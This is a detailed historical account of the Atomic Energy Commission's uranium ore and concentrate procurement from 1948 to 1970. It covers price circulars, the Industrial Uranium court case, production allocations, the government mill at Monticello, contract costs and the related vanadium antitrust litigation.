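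Sometimes the milling company bought the ore. Anaconda ran the Bluewater station as the AEC's agent and later bought 182,280 tons of the ore for its own mill, while the AEC sold the rest to other companies. At Mexican Hat, the AEC advanced Texas-Zinc $1.5 million to buy ore before the mill started, took a mortgage on the ore, and recovered the money by paying less for the first concentrate.

Between 1949 and 1965 the AEC bought 3,368,809 tons of ore. It sent 907,917 tons to its own mill at Monticello and sold the other 2,460,892 to private companies. Its purchases were about 4% of the roughly 86 million tons that mills in the program treated through 1970. That total includes ore milled after 1962, when the AEC had almost stopped buying, so its share was higher in the early years. The Court of Claims put the country's production up to March 1962 at about 40 million tons and the AEC's purchases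 at about 3.5 million, or 9%. Even in that period, more than 90% of the ore went straight from mines to private mills.

The AEC also helped miners directly. It searched for ore, and where its drilling found some on public land it had reserved for exploration, it leased the land to miners for a royalty. It had granted 49 such leases by March 1962. It worked with other agencies to improve more than 1,200 miles of road to mines and mills. These programs increased the supply of ore, but a miner's income still depended on what his mill was allowed or required to pay him.

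### A miner sent from one buyer to another

The Industrial Uranium Company, formed in Utah in 1955, mined on the Navajo reservation in Monument Valley, Arizona. It made its first sale to the AEC at Monticello in April 1956. The AEC bought its ore under written contracts and paid the Circular 5 price for the uranium and the vanadium.

Early in 1957 the AEC told the company that its deliveries to Monticello would end on February 28 and suggested that the company write to Texas-Zinc, which was about to start buying ore at Mexican Hat, some 30 miles from the mines. Texas-Zinc paid the same prices, including for vanadium, because its AEC contract required it to. The AEC covered the expense by including 22.5 cents for vanadium in the price of each pound of Texas-Zinc's concentrate. Of this, 20 cents was for the vanadium in ore bought from independents and 2.5 cents was for a royalty that Texas-Zinc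 owed the Navajo tribe.

By then the AEC wanted to stop paying for vanadium in the ore. It left Circular 5 as it was and amended the mill contracts as they came up for revision, mostly in late 1957 and 1958. Each amendment took the cost of vanadium out of the price of concentrate and released the mill from paying miners for it. Texas-Zinc's amendment, signed in August 1958, cut its concentrate price from $8.15 to $7.95 a pound, removing exactly the 20 cents that had covered independents' vanadium. Texas-Zinc stopped paying Industrial Uranium for vanadium as of August 1.

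The company then looked for another buyer. It asked to deliver to Monticello again, but the AEC refused. The company arranged to send ore to more distant mills, but it could not meet their grade requirements and the haul cost too much. In November 1958 it proposed building a mill with another mining company, and the manager of the AEC's Grand Junction office replied that the area had enough mills. A year later the Kerr-McGee mill at Shiprock tentatively agreed to pay for the vanadium in 3,000 tons of ore a month. The AEC refused to approve the sale because the company already had a contract to deliver 72,000 tons a year to Texas-Zinc.

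After February 1957, the AEC had no contract to buy ore from Industrial Uranium, except for three months in 1958 when Texas-Zinc's mill was shut down and Monticello took the ore. The AEC still decided which mill the company used, whether another mill could buy the company's ore, and whether the company was paid for its vanadium.

### Whether miners could enforce the guarantees

The company's best hope was that Circular 5 itself bound the government. When Scott and Heppenstall examined that question in 1958, a court had ruled on the AEC's price guarantees only once, in *Radium Mines, Inc. v. United States* (1957). That case concerned Circular 1, a ten-year guarantee for very rich ore. The government argued that the circular merely invited miners to make offers, which the AEC could accept or decline. The court disagreed, reasoning that the government had restricted private dealings in uranium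 so heavily that no prudent person would have produced any without an assured government market. Radium Mines still lost, because its ore did not meet the circular's terms.

Scott and Heppenstall concluded that a circular was probably an offer that a miner accepted by delivering ore. A miner who had spent money on a mine but had not yet delivered ore was less secure, because ordinary contract law lets someone withdraw an offer at any time before it is accepted, even after calling it irrevocable. That miner would need to rely on promissory estoppel, under which a court enforces a promise if the person who made it should have expected others to act on it, they did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice.

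Such a miner faced a strong precedent. In *James Baird Co. v. Gimbel Bros.* (1933), Judge Learned Hand had held that promissory estoppel did not apply to an offer that asked for a specific promise or act in return. Scott and Heppenstall thought that the uranium guarantees might be an exception, because the AEC had made its offer to any number of sellers for a fixed number of years and did not need a quick answer from any of them. They also expected a court to strike down the rule that let the AEC keep ore below the minimum grade, since the value of the ore was unrelated to the cost of weighing and assaying it.

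Scott and Heppenstall were less sympathetic to a complaint from the Uranium Institute of America, which represented ore producers. The institute was studying whether the AEC had broken federal rules on publishing agency procedures by negotiating individual ore purchases outside the Colorado Plateau. Scott and Heppenstall replied that those contracts were voluntary. This was true in law, but a miner who turned down the AEC's terms had no other customer.

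Industrial Uranium had delivered its ore, so its claim was stronger than that of a miner who had only dug a mine. The Court of Claims decided *Industrial Uranium Co. v. United States* largely in the company's favor, and entered judgment in August 1967. The government had put forward several reasons why the guarantee did not apply:

- Circular 5 covered carnotite-type ore, and the company's ore was not carnotite in the geological sense. The court held that the term meant what miners took it to mean, which was the Plateau's ore containing uranium and vanadium.
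- The circular guaranteed prices only for ore delivered at Monticello. The court answered that the AEC itself had forced the company to deliver to private mills.
- The guarantee covered only 1,000 tons a year from each seller. The court found that the AEC required contracts for larger deliveries in order to settle the amounts and timing, and could not use them to lower the price. If the limit had applied, the AEC would have promised to buy only 3 to 5% of the country's ore.
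- Some of the ore contained more than 6% lime, which the circular excluded. Here the government won. The AEC had let mills buy such ore at a reduced price, but the court treated those purchases as separate arrangements outside the guarantee.

The company received $645,000 of the $779,209 it would have earned if all its vanadium had been covered. One judge dissented, arguing that the company had never promised to deliver ore that was uniformly low in lime, and that a promise to pay for vanadium nobody wanted should not be extended beyond its exact terms.

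The AEC therefore could not use a mill contract to take back what it had promised miners in a published circular. But Industrial Uranium waited nine years for its money, and it sold its ore to Texas-Zinc without the vanadium payment the whole time the guarantee was in force. The award covered the unpaid vanadium but not the AEC's refusals to let the company use another mill or build its own.

### The AEC stops expanding

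Miners had planned to work out their known ore before Circular 5 expired in March 1962, so they had little reason to look for more. To keep them exploring, the AEC in May 1956 combined its flat $8 price through 1966 with a promise to buy all the concentrate that American mills made from American ore. The only limit was 500 tons of uranium oxide a year from any one mining property or operation. It took about 200,000 tons of average Plateau ore to yield that much oxide, so the limit affected hardly anyone.

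An advisory panel had recommended earlier that year that the AEC guarantee to buy a certain tonnage instead of guaranteeing a price. The AEC declined, saying that miners would not know whether they could sell their output and that it would need an allocation system to give every producer a share. By the end of 1958 it had decided to introduce such a system.

The change came because miners had found so much ore. Scott and Heppenstall put the country's proven and potential reserves at about 2 million tons in 1948 and more than 78 million by March 1958. Large discoveries in Wyoming and around Grants, New Mexico, came soon after the 1956 promise. On October 28, 1957, Johnson announced that the AEC would hold production at about the level it was already committed to buy. It also withdrew its officials' authority to negotiate new concentrate contracts.

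For the next five months the Grand Junction office compared ore reserves with milling capacity in each district. On April 2, 1958, the AEC allowed a limited expansion of about 2,500 tons of oxide a year. It used the expansion to provide for more ore from areas short of milling capacity, including southeast Texas, the Gas Hills and Crooks Gap in Wyoming, and the mountains west of Denver.

Purchases nevertheless rose by three-quarters between fiscal 1958 and fiscal 1961, as many of the mills that the AEC had contracted for in 1956 and 1957 were only starting up. Companies had built mills because they were offered long contracts, and the AEC could not cancel a contract on its own, so it had to keep buying more uranium than it wanted.

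The AEC had more freedom over the period after March 1962, because it had announced purchases for those years but had not yet put all of them into contracts. On November 24, 1958, it withdrew the 1956 program for any ore developed from that day on, so that ore had no assured buyer after March 1962. The AEC would still buy "appropriate quantities" of concentrate from reserves that owners had developed earlier in reliance on its announcement. This resembles promissory estoppel, in that people who had acted on the promise kept at least part of its benefit.

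### How allocations worked

To carry out the new policy, the AEC had to decide how much uranium each mine had been ready to produce on November 24, 1958. It gave each eligible property an allocation, which was the amount of its uranium that the AEC would pay for after March 1962.

Mine owners asked for allocations on more than 2,500 properties. The AEC checked whether each property had developed reserves by the cutoff date, and found that many had none. In some areas the ore lay in irregular pockets that miners did not normally measure before digging, so the AEC used the property's production between July 1956 and June 1960 instead. It issued 800 allocations. It did not consider whether a mine could make a profit, so some owners received allocations for ore that they were unlikely to dig.

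The AEC rewrote the mill contracts to enforce the allocations. Each contract listed the properties that the milling company controlled and the number of pounds the AEC would buy from each. An allocation was a quantity of uranium in ore, but the AEC bought uranium in concentrate, so the two sides agreed on a recovery factor to convert between the two.

If the company also wanted to buy ore from an independent, it had to sign an ore purchase agreement that named the property and the maximum quantity, and send the agreement to the AEC for approval. The AEC would buy no more from a mill than the sum of the amounts for all these properties.

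As an example of the calculation, suppose the Mesa mill has its own mine and agreements with two independent mines, North and South, and that the agreed recovery factor is 80%. All the quantities are invented.

| Property | Allocation, pounds in ore | AEC will buy, pounds in concentrate |
|---|---|---|
| Mesa's own mine | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| North | 200,000 | 160,000 |
| South | 100,000 | 80,000 |
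| Total | 1,300,000 | 1,040,000 |

At $8 a pound, Mesa can sell the AEC concentrate worth $8.32 million. If South delivers ore containing only 60,000 pounds, the AEC will buy 32,000 pounds less concentrate, and Mesa loses $256,000 in sales. Mesa cannot make up the difference with extra ore from its own mine or from North, because the AEC did not allow a mill to substitute one property's ore for another's. Mesa can sell any surplus privately if it finds a buyer.

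The ban on substitution probably helped the independents. Under Circular 5, the AEC had to order mills to take the independents' ore. Under the allocations, Mesa could sell the AEC more only by buying ore from a property with an unused allocation.

The allocations also held many small independent mines to an output too low to cover their costs, an AEC review found. In June 1962 the AEC therefore let mills buy ore containing up to 20,000 pounds of oxide a year from each of some 600 small properties, under contracts it approved, with a limit of one million pounds a year for the whole group. Split equally, that limit allowed each property about 1,700 pounds a year, the oxide in roughly 330 tons of ore at 0.25%.

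By then Circular 5 had expired, and apart from two special arrangements the AEC had stopped buying ore. Milling companies no longer had to pay independent miners the prices in a published schedule. Their contracts required them to pay a "reasonable" price, which the miner had to negotiate with the mill.

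## The government-owned mill at Monticello

The AEC bought nearly all its concentrate from milling companies, but it also owned one mill, at Monticello in southeastern Utah. It owned the ore and the concentrate there too, and paid contractors to run the plant. Monticello treated ore that private mills could not take, and it was the first plant to use a process that several private mills later adopted. The AEC's negotiators could also have used the mill to learn what milling cost, but there is no evidence that they did.

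### From vanadium plant to government mill

In 1942 the Defense Plant Corporation, a federal agency that financed war factories, spent $875,000 on a mill at Monticello that could treat 120 tons of ore a day. The Vanadium Corporation of America ran it. The mill later passed to the War Assets Administration, which disposed of surplus government property, and the AEC bought it on July 28, 1948.

By then the AEC had committed itself to the site. In Circular 3, issued that April, it promised miners minimum prices for ore delivered at Monticello. In August the American Smelting and Refining Company began buying ore there as the AEC's agent. The AEC therefore needed a mill to process the ore it had promised to buy.

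The Galigher Company, a Salt Lake City engineering firm, rebuilt the plant for $1,191,000 and started it in September 1949. It could now treat 100 tons of ore a day. Like the Naturita mill, it roasted the ore with salt, leached it with sodium carbonate, and recovered vanadium as well as uranium. Galigher also managed the government's housing for the workers and tested ore samples to see whether the mill could treat them.

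A local newspaper article, *AEC Uranium Plant in Monticello Employs New Refining Principle*, reports that visitors toured the mill at its trial run and that guards checked them in and out at the gate. The article gives no production tonnage because the AEC kept it secret. The mill employed about 80 people and had the largest payroll in the county.

Galigher gave up the contract at the end of March 1956. It had told the AEC that it wanted more time for its engineering and consulting business, according to *National Lead Discuss Contract at Monticello Mill*, a newspaper report from early that year. The AEC replaced it with the National Lead Company, which already ran the agency's ore-processing laboratory at Winchester, Massachusetts, and its pilot plant at Grand Junction. National Lead operated the mill until it closed on January 15, 1960.

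### Costs plus a fixed fee

The AEC already owned the uranium at Monticello, so Galigher and National Lead never sold it any. The AEC repaid their costs and added a fixed fee, as the Army had done at its wartime plants.

The AEC used contracts of this kind throughout the weapons program. It paid General Electric's costs to run the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, and Union Carbide's to run the uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The *Ninth Semiannual Report of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1951) explains that the agency used cost contracts when nobody could estimate the cost of the work well enough to fix a price. The AEC normally paid for concentrate by the pound. Union Carbide worked under both arrangements at once, since it also sold the agency concentrate from its own mills in Colorado.

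The two kinds of contract gave companies different reasons to be efficient. Suppose the AEC owned the hypothetical Mesa mill and its ore, and paid an operator its costs plus $100,000 a year. The next table compares that operator with the private owner in the earlier example, who sells 480,000 pounds a year at $10.27 a pound.

| Change at the Mesa mill | Private owner's yearly profit | Fixed-fee operator's yearly fee |
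|---|---|---|
| None | $480,000 | $100,000 |
| Recovery rises from 80% to 90% | about $1,096,000 | $100,000 |
| Milling costs $1 a ton more | $380,000 | $100,000 |

Under a fixed fee, the AEC takes the gains and losses. Each pound from the government's Mesa mill would cost $8.23 at 80% recovery and $7.31 at 90%, excluding the cost of the plant. The operator would earn the same either way, so he would have little incentive to raise recovery.

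The fixed fee at least did not reward waste. The AEC's procurement rules prohibited fees set as a percentage of costs, which would have let contractors earn more by spending more. The AEC also supervised its cost contractors closely. Galigher needed the agency's approval for plans to build or modify the plant, and AEC auditors checked contractors' spending. Private mills needed less supervision because the AEC paid them only for the concentrate it received.

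### The Durango lease

The AEC owned a mill at Durango, Colorado, but did not run it. Early in World War II, the federal Reconstruction Finance Corporation acquired an old lead smelter there and had United States Vanadium convert it to produce vanadium. United States Vanadium bought the plant in 1944 and closed it the next year. The AEC then bought it and, in October 1948, leased it to the Vanadium Corporation of America until June 1953, with an option to buy.

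The Vanadium Corporation found its own ore, covered its own costs and sold the concentrate to the AEC at a negotiated price. The AEC's only other role was to provide the plant.

| | Naturita | Durango until 1953 | Monticello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the plant | Vanadium Corporation | AEC | AEC |
| Owner of the ore in the mill | Vanadium Corporation | Vanadium Corporation | AEC |
| What the AEC paid | Price per pound | Price per pound | Costs plus a fixed fee |
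| Who gained from better recovery | Vanadium Corporation, until the next negotiation | Vanadium Corporation, until the next negotiation | AEC |

The lease let the company start milling without first buying a plant, when nobody knew how long the government would keep buying uranium. After nearly five years in the business, the company took up the option. Durango produced 7.85 million pounds of uranium oxide over its whole life under AEC contracts, compared with 4.58 million at Monticello.

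In 1948 the AEC acquired two mills, and within five years it had transferred one to private ownership while keeping the usual contract for its output. It could probably have done the same with Monticello, since companies were willing to own mills, but it had other uses for that mill.

### Ore that private mills could not treat

Some kinds of ore are expensive or impossible for a given mill to process. Ore with a lot of lime, for example, uses up the acid that a mill needs to dissolve the uranium. A miner with unusual ore could therefore find that no private mill within reach would buy it.

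Most of the AEC's ore purchases at Monticello followed its published circulars, but Albrethsen and McGinley write that it also signed separate agreements for many kinds of ore that did not meet the circulars' specifications. These agreements gave independent miners a market when no private mill in their area could treat their ore.

In the mill's early years, Galigher had to treat large amounts of ore from Temple Mountain, Utah, that contained asphalt. The ore was low in vanadium and unsuitable for roasting with salt. Galigher had to roast it first at a lower temperature, and even then the mill extracted only 80 to 85% of the uranium, compared with 93% from ordinary ore.

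Most of Monticello's ore came from small independent mines and from land that the AEC had explored and then leased to miners. Neither Galigher nor National Lead supplied the mill from its own mines, so neither had the usual reason to favor its own ore over other miners'.

The AEC still decided who could use the Monticello mill, as its dealings with the Industrial Uranium Company show. For miners, the mill was a backup that the AEC could offer or withdraw.

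The mill was also small, treating about 1% of all the ore milled in the program and just over a quarter of the ore that the AEC itself bought. The AEC kept buying ore at Monticello for two years after it closed the mill, and sold that ore to private mills nearby. By 1960, private mills could evidently handle the ore the AEC was still buying there.

### Trying out new processes

The AEC developed milling methods at Winchester and at its Grand Junction pilot plant, a small plant for testing processes on real ore. National Lead Company's *Summary Report, 1954-1959* (1959) describes the two sites as a single raw materials laboratory run under one AEC contract. The AEC shared its results with private companies and tested miners' ore for free.

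The Monticello mill let the AEC test processes at full size and learn what a pilot plant could not show. In November 1955 the AEC opened a 400-ton-a-day section there, the first plant to use a process called resin-in-pulp.

Resin-in-pulp avoids filtering, a slow step in milling. After leaching, the dissolved uranium is in a liquid mixed with ground rock. The coarse sand settles out quickly, but the fine particles, called slimes, do not, and they are difficult to filter. The mill removes the sand and leaves the slimes in the liquid, which forms a thin mud called pulp. It then brings the pulp into contact with small resin beads, and the uranium attaches to them. Operators separate the beads from the pulp and wash them with a nitrate solution, which removes the uranium. Adding ammonia to this solution precipitates the uranium as a solid.

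National Lead's staff at the pilot plant helped design the new section and worked with Galigher to get it running. The AEC also expanded the older section's capacity to about 200 tons a day and stopped recovering vanadium there.

At least five private mills then used resin-in-pulp.

| Mill | Opened | Initial capacity, tons of ore a day |
|---|---|---|
| Tuba City, Arizona | June 1956 | 260 |
| Moab, Utah | October 1956 | 1,500 |
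| Maybell, Colorado | November 1957 | 300 |
| Federal-Radorock, Gas Hills, Wyoming | October 1959 | 580 |
| Union Carbide, Gas Hills, Wyoming | January 1960 | 500 |

Monticello may not deserve all the credit for this. The Tuba City mill opened only seven months after Monticello's new section, and the Moab mill eleven months after, so their designers probably chose the process before Monticello had run for long and may have relied mainly on the pilot plant's results. The designers of the three later mills had much more time to learn from Monticello.

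The ore arriving at Monticello contained more and more lime, which soon made acid leaching impractical. In August 1958 National Lead switched the resin section to leaching with an alkaline solution in pressurized vessels, at about 300 tons a day, and shut the older section. The Moab mill made a similar change in 1961 for the same reason. When the Tuba City mill needed new equipment to treat ore containing up to 25% lime, its owner bought some of it from the AEC, which was dismantling Monticello.

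Private companies also developed new methods, and they paid for their own mistakes. The Climax mill first used a new method that precipitated uranium as a phosphate, but the product was poor, and the company switched to solvent extraction in 1956. Vitro added its own version of solvent extraction in 1957. The industry would still have made progress without a government mill, but at Monticello the AEC could pay for a full-size trial without having to earn the money back before a contract ended.

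Resin-in-pulp did not remain the best method for long. By the late 1960s, the owner of the Moab mill had abandoned it as obsolete and expensive to run.

The AEC also used Monticello to study radiation hazards to mill workers. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Administrative Record for Operable Units I, II* (2023) lists a 1958 report, edited by R. G. Beverly, on controlling these hazards at the mill. The AEC hoped to develop survey methods and safety measures that private mills could also use.

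### What Monticello's uranium cost

Monticello treated 903,298 tons of ore under AEC ownership, according to a 1963 audit. The AEC's production records list 907,917 tons, but Albrethsen and McGinley consider the audit more accurate. The mill recovered 83% of the uranium oxide and delivered 4,583,028 pounds, about 1.3% of what the AEC bought in the whole program.

| Operator | Tons of ore | Average grade | Recovery | Pounds of oxide | Average cost per pound |
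|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galigher, 1949–1956 | 318,242 | 0.29% | 78% | 1,438,879 | $11.16 |
| National Lead, 1956–1960 | 585,056 | 0.32% | 85% | 3,144,149 | $9.36 |
| Total | 903,298 | 0.31% | 83% | 4,583,028 | $9.92 |

Much of the improvement under National Lead came from the plant it took over. Galigher treated an average of about 130 tons a day over its whole contract. National Lead averaged about 420 tons in a mill the AEC had just enlarged, which spread the fixed costs over many more pounds.

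The average cost for a single fiscal year ranged from $9.11 to $33.80 a pound. The mill can have produced only a little uranium in the $33.80 year, at most about 150,000 pounds. Any more would have raised the overall average above $9.92, even if every other year had cost $9.11. The $33.80 year was most likely the first, when the mill delivered nothing until January 1950.

The next table compares Monticello with private mills that sold to the AEC in roughly the same years. The last column subtracts the cost of the ore at Circular 5 prices, as in the earlier comparison of Durango, Climax and Vitro.

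| Mill and contract period | Average per pound | Left after ore at Circular 5 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Monticello under Galigher, 1949–1956 | $11.16 | $5.73 |
| Durango, 1948–1958 | $11.27 | $5.98 |
| Climax, 1950–1960 | $10.71 | $6.18 |
| Vitro, 1951–1956 | $14.30 | $9.49 |
| Monticello under National Lead, 1956–1960 | $9.36 | $4.32 |
| Vitro, 1956–1961 | $10.23 | $5.42 |
| Tuba City, 1956–1962 | $10.88 | $6.11 |

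Monticello's costs look respectable, especially for a mill that took difficult ore, but comparing them with private mills' prices somewhat overstates its performance. Private prices had to cover a profit and the cost of the plant. Monticello's costs included a management fee instead of a profit, and Albrethsen and McGinley do not say whether those costs included the plant. The initial rebuilding alone would add 26 cents a pound if spread over all the mill's output.

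Vanadium could distort the comparison in the other direction. Monticello produced 2.34 million pounds of vanadium oxide under Galigher, worth about $2.3 million at the price the AEC paid private mills. If the AEC charged all of the mill's costs to uranium, the uranium cost for those years is overstated by up to $1.60 a pound.

The mill also recovered less of the uranium in its ore than the best private plants did. Its 83% recovery was higher than Durango's 80%, but Vitro recovered 89%, Tuba City 90%, Climax 93% and Moab 96%.

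### Whether the AEC used it to check private costs

Owning the Monticello mill could have helped the AEC check what private mills told it about their costs. Vitro's first contract paid 28% more per pound than uranium cost to produce at Monticello under Galigher, which would have given an AEC negotiator a good reason to ask for a lower price. Vitro's next contract, signed in October 1956, cut the price by more than $4 per pound. But Vitro had expanded its mill and had five years to recover its first investment, so the lower price doesn't show that Monticello's costs influenced the talks.

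There is no direct evidence on this point. Neither Albrethsen and McGinley's account of how the AEC set concentrate prices nor the AEC's 1951 explanation mentions the costs of a government mill.

According to the same 1951 report, the AEC also used other contractors' costs to check the prices it paid for refining. After buying concentrate, it paid companies per unit to refine the uranium into feed materials, the forms that its plutonium and enrichment plants needed. The AEC compared each proposed price with what its other contractors had spent on similar work, or with an estimate by its own engineers. It then reviewed the price, usually every three months, with access to the company's books. Its concentrate contracts fixed prices for years at a time, so it had fewer chances to make such comparisons.

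AEC officials at Grand Junction supervised Monticello and negotiated with the private mills, so they probably looked at Monticello's costs at some point. But the mill was a poor standard for judging private mills' costs, because it treated an unusual mix of ore and the AEC rebuilt it twice after it opened. The pilot plant offered a more direct way to estimate what a particular process would cost on a particular ore.

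Monticello also could not replace a private mill that held out for a high price. Even if it had delivered all of Galigher's uranium by June 1955, that would have been only 11% of the AEC's purchases up to then, and its share fell as the industry grew. By the time the mill closed, the AEC wanted less uranium than its suppliers could produce and was paying about $8 a pound at Durango, less than Monticello's average cost under National Lead.

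### How many mills the government had

Of the five Utah sites that Ringholz (1994) lists as AEC milling facilities in *Uranium Mining in Utah*, only Monticello belonged to the AEC. Vitro owned the Salt Lake City mill and Texas-Zinc owned the one at Mexican Hat. Albrethsen and McGinley list no mill at the other two sites, La Sal and Blanding, that sold concentrate to the AEC. Some popular histories nonetheless describe a group of federal mills, and Ringholz writes that private industry later bought them.

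The AEC sold one mill, at Durango, Colorado, to a private company, but nobody took over Monticello as a working mill. The AEC dismantled it, and in 2000 the Department of Energy gave the site to the city for a park, according to the department's *Monticello, Utah, Disposal and Processing Sites* (2025).

People at the time distinguished the AEC's mill from the private ones. In a report on the AEC's figures for 1956, Time magazine counted the agency's plant at Monticello and eleven privately owned ones. The private mills are easy to mistake for government ones because every uranium mill needed an AEC license and sold its output to the AEC, and some stood beside the AEC's own ore-buying stations.

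## What the leverage secured and what it left out

Private mills supplied almost 99% of the mill concentrate that the AEC bought, so the program's results depended on the contracts with their owners. The AEC bought 231,903 pounds of uranium oxide in fiscal 1948 and 35,291,150 pounds in fiscal 1961, about 152 times as much. Albrethsen and McGinley put the program's total at 348.8 million pounds and $2.98 billion. That includes 1.5 million pounds from phosphate plants and other minor sources, which cost an average of $14.25 a pound.

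### Output and cost

The next table divides the AEC's purchases from mills into three periods. The first ends in June 1957, shortly before the AEC stopped expanding production. The second ends three months after the flat $8 price began.

| Fiscal years | Pounds of oxide (millions) | Share of pounds | Cost (millions) | Average price per pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1957 | 36.5 | 10% | $406 | $11.13 |
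| 1958–1962 | 152.8 | 44% | $1,332 | $8.72 |
| 1963–1971 | 158.1 | 46% | $1,220 | $7.72 |

The AEC set out to end a uranium shortage, but domestic uranium was slow to arrive. By June 1955, eight years after the Naturita contract, the AEC had bought about 6,500 tons of oxide from American mills. The Army had already bought 10,000 tons, most of it foreign, by the start of 1947. Only 10% of the program's uranium had arrived by June 1957, and four months later the AEC announced that it did not want production to expand further. The AEC spent $2.55 billion, or 86% of the program's money, after June 1957.

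In November 1962 the AEC said that the mills, at their current rate, would produce far more uranium than it needed through 1970. It kept buying until December 1970, partly because it still needed some of the uranium and partly to keep a uranium industry alive until nuclear power stations needed fuel. This partly worked, since ten mills were still under contract when the program ended and some had found other customers. The Kermac mill at Ambrosia Lake produced 54.8 million pounds during its contract and sold 43.3 million to the AEC, leaving about a fifth for other buyers.

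### What the mill contracts added

The mill contracts can't explain the whole increase, because the AEC was also doing other things to get uranium. Several hundred geologists from the AEC and the U.S. Geological Survey searched for ore between 1948 and 1956, and the government reserved about 700 square miles of public land for the work. They published their results for anyone to use. Another agency, the Defense Minerals Exploration Administration, helped pay for private exploration. From 1951 to 1960 the AEC also paid bonuses on the first ore from new mines, and for much of that time it improved roads to mines and mills.

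Above all, the AEC raised the price of ore. The Tenth Circuit's *Union Carbide and Carbon Corporation v. Nisley* (1961), a federal appeals court ruling in a suit by independent miners, records what the mills had paid before the AEC set prices. Union Carbide's subsidiary first offered to pay for uranium in January 1946, at 30 cents for ore containing 0.75%. The Vanadium Corporation of America offered 50 cents a pound for similar ore in the spring of 1947. From 1951, miners could get $4.00 a pound under Circular 5 for much poorer ore, containing 0.20%. Without that increase, new mills would probably have had far less ore to treat.

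Yet the ore price had been in place for four years by fiscal 1955, when the AEC bought only 4.25 million pounds. Over the next four years purchases rose sevenfold, although the circular's prices stayed the same and the average price of concentrate fell from $12.25 to $9.12. The increase came from added milling capacity. Mills that opened after June 1955 supplied about two-thirds of all the concentrate the AEC bought. No company would have built one without a contract, because the AEC was the only customer.

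This doesn't fully separate the two effects. A company had to show it had enough ore before the AEC would negotiate, so the ore price and the drilling helped produce the mill contracts too. The announcement of October 1957 allows a cleaner comparison, because the AEC stopped expanding its mill contracts but kept paying and guaranteeing Circular 5 prices for another four and a half years. If the ore price alone had been enough, miners should have carried on much as before.

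They expected the opposite, Time reported. E. P. Chapman Jr., a mining engineer in Albuquerque, said a miner without a mill had no market and so no reason to look for uranium. Clyde Weed, the president of Anaconda, which had a mill, said his company would explore more slowly and leave any good new deposits in the ground until demand recovered. Both men had an interest in more contracts, and they spoke within days of the news. But Jesse Johnson, the AEC official who announced the freeze, agreed that prospectors would need a new incentive. The known reserves would last about ten years at the production rate planned for 1959, and Johnson also conceded that he did not know how much ore the country would need by then.

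### Bargaining power

In 1950 the Vanadium Corporation and Union Carbide ran every mill in the program except Monticello, and they had the staff who knew how to treat the ore. Federal prosecutors had indicted both companies on antitrust charges in June 1946 over their vanadium business, according to the Tenth Circuit. The AEC signed its first contract with the Vanadium Corporation eleven months later. In September 1948 the government replaced the indictment with a similar criminal charge, and that same year the AEC leased its mill at Durango to the Vanadium Corporation. The criminal case lasted until June 1957, throughout the AEC's effort to increase production.

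The AEC was the companies' only legal customer, but its power over them was limited because it needed the uranium and they knew it. In these years it agreed to take vanadium they could not sell and gave away the results of its milling research. It also accepted rising prices, although these partly reflected the cost of new plants.

The AEC's position improved as other companies came in. Anaconda, a copper producer, opened its New Mexico mill in 1953, and oil companies such as Phillips Petroleum and Kerr-McGee followed. By the late 1950s the AEC could turn down proposals.

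In May 1958 the AEC lifted the ban on private sales, but this gave the companies almost no extra power because there were hardly any private buyers. Scott and Heppenstall cite a former AEC official who estimated in December 1957 that all the nuclear power plants in the free world would need 15,000 to 20,000 tons of uranium oxide over the following ten years. American mills sold the AEC 17,646 tons in fiscal 1961 alone. A spokesman for the ore producers' Uranium Institute of America thought the industry was about twelve years ahead of its commercial market. The first private sale came in 1966, eight years after the ban ended.

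The miners had the weakest position, particularly those outside the Colorado Plateau. The AEC guaranteed those miners a price only for ore with at least 10% uranium oxide, a hundred times the minimum grade on the Plateau. Scott and Heppenstall thought the AEC set the standard so high because it preferred to negotiate purchases one at a time.

Once a company had a signed contract, though, the AEC lost much of its advantage. When it wanted smaller deliveries in November 1962, it had to ask for volunteers. In return it offered the extra purchases of 1969 and 1970, so it reduced its yearly purchases by agreeing to buy more uranium in total. The talks began in 1963, and the last company signed in November 1965. Several companies declined to take part, and eleven joined. Those eleven had begun cutting production during the talks, under letters that let them make up the missing deliveries if the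 talks failed. The AEC got the reduction it wanted, with purchases falling from 31.5 million pounds in fiscal 1963 to 20.4 million in fiscal 1966.

### What the mills earned

The AEC included a profit in each price it negotiated, but it did not base prices on audited costs until 1969, so the evidence on what companies actually earned is indirect. The best evidence comes from audits covering 1963 to 1968, because the AEC used them to calculate its prices for 1969 and 1970.

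Union Carbide's mill in the Gas Hills of Wyoming had an audited cost of about $4.44 a pound, as calculated earlier from its lowest yearly price. The AEC paid $8.00 a pound during the audited years, so the mill earned about $3.56 on each pound, or 80% of its cost.

Union Carbide's costs may have been unusually low, but the AEC paid an average of $5.54 in the last six months of the program, which corresponds to a cost of about $4.64 under the formula. That cost would have left a margin of $3.36 at the old price. This estimate is rough because the average includes concentrate from purchased ore, which the formula did not cover, and because the auditors may have disallowed some real expenses. The mills still delivering in 1970 had also outlasted about twenty others, so their costs were probably lower than the industry's average in 1963.

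Paying every mill the same price seems to have been generous to the efficient ones. Prices based on audited costs saved the AEC about $39 million in 1969 and 1970 compared with paying $8.00 a pound for the same uranium. The AEC could have asked for audits earlier, but it had announced the $8 price in 1956 to persuade companies to keep exploring, and a price that fell with a company's costs would have given them less reason to do so.

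### The vanadium cases

The AEC's two earliest suppliers also faced private lawsuits over vanadium. In November 1949, Continental Ore Company, a partnership led by the metals trader Henry Leir, sued the Vanadium Corporation, Union Carbide and several Union Carbide subsidiaries. It alleged that from about 1933 they had conspired to monopolize vanadium oxide, which mills make from ore, and ferrovanadium, the alloy that steelmakers buy. The defendants had allegedly bought nearly all the accessible ore, fixed prices, divided sales among themselves and refused to sell oxide to competitors. Continental claimed that they produced over 99% of the country's ferrovanadium and over 90% of its vanadium oxide between 1933 and 1949.

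Continental had tried to enter the business five times, through partnerships with other manufacturers, a vanadium product of its own and exports to Canada, and it blamed the defendants for each failure. A jury found for the defendants, and an appeals court upheld the verdict, finding that Continental had not shown that their conduct caused its losses. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Continental Ore Co. v. Union Carbide & Carbon Corp.* (1962) overturned that decision. The justices held that the appeals court was wrong to treat the five failures as five separate lawsuits, and that Continental did not have to prove it had tried every other source of oxide before blaming the defendants. They also held that the trial judge should have let the jury hear evidence about Canada, where a Union Carbide subsidiary had bought vanadium for the Canadian government. They sent the case back for a new trial, so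 the ruling did not establish that the companies had run a monopoly.

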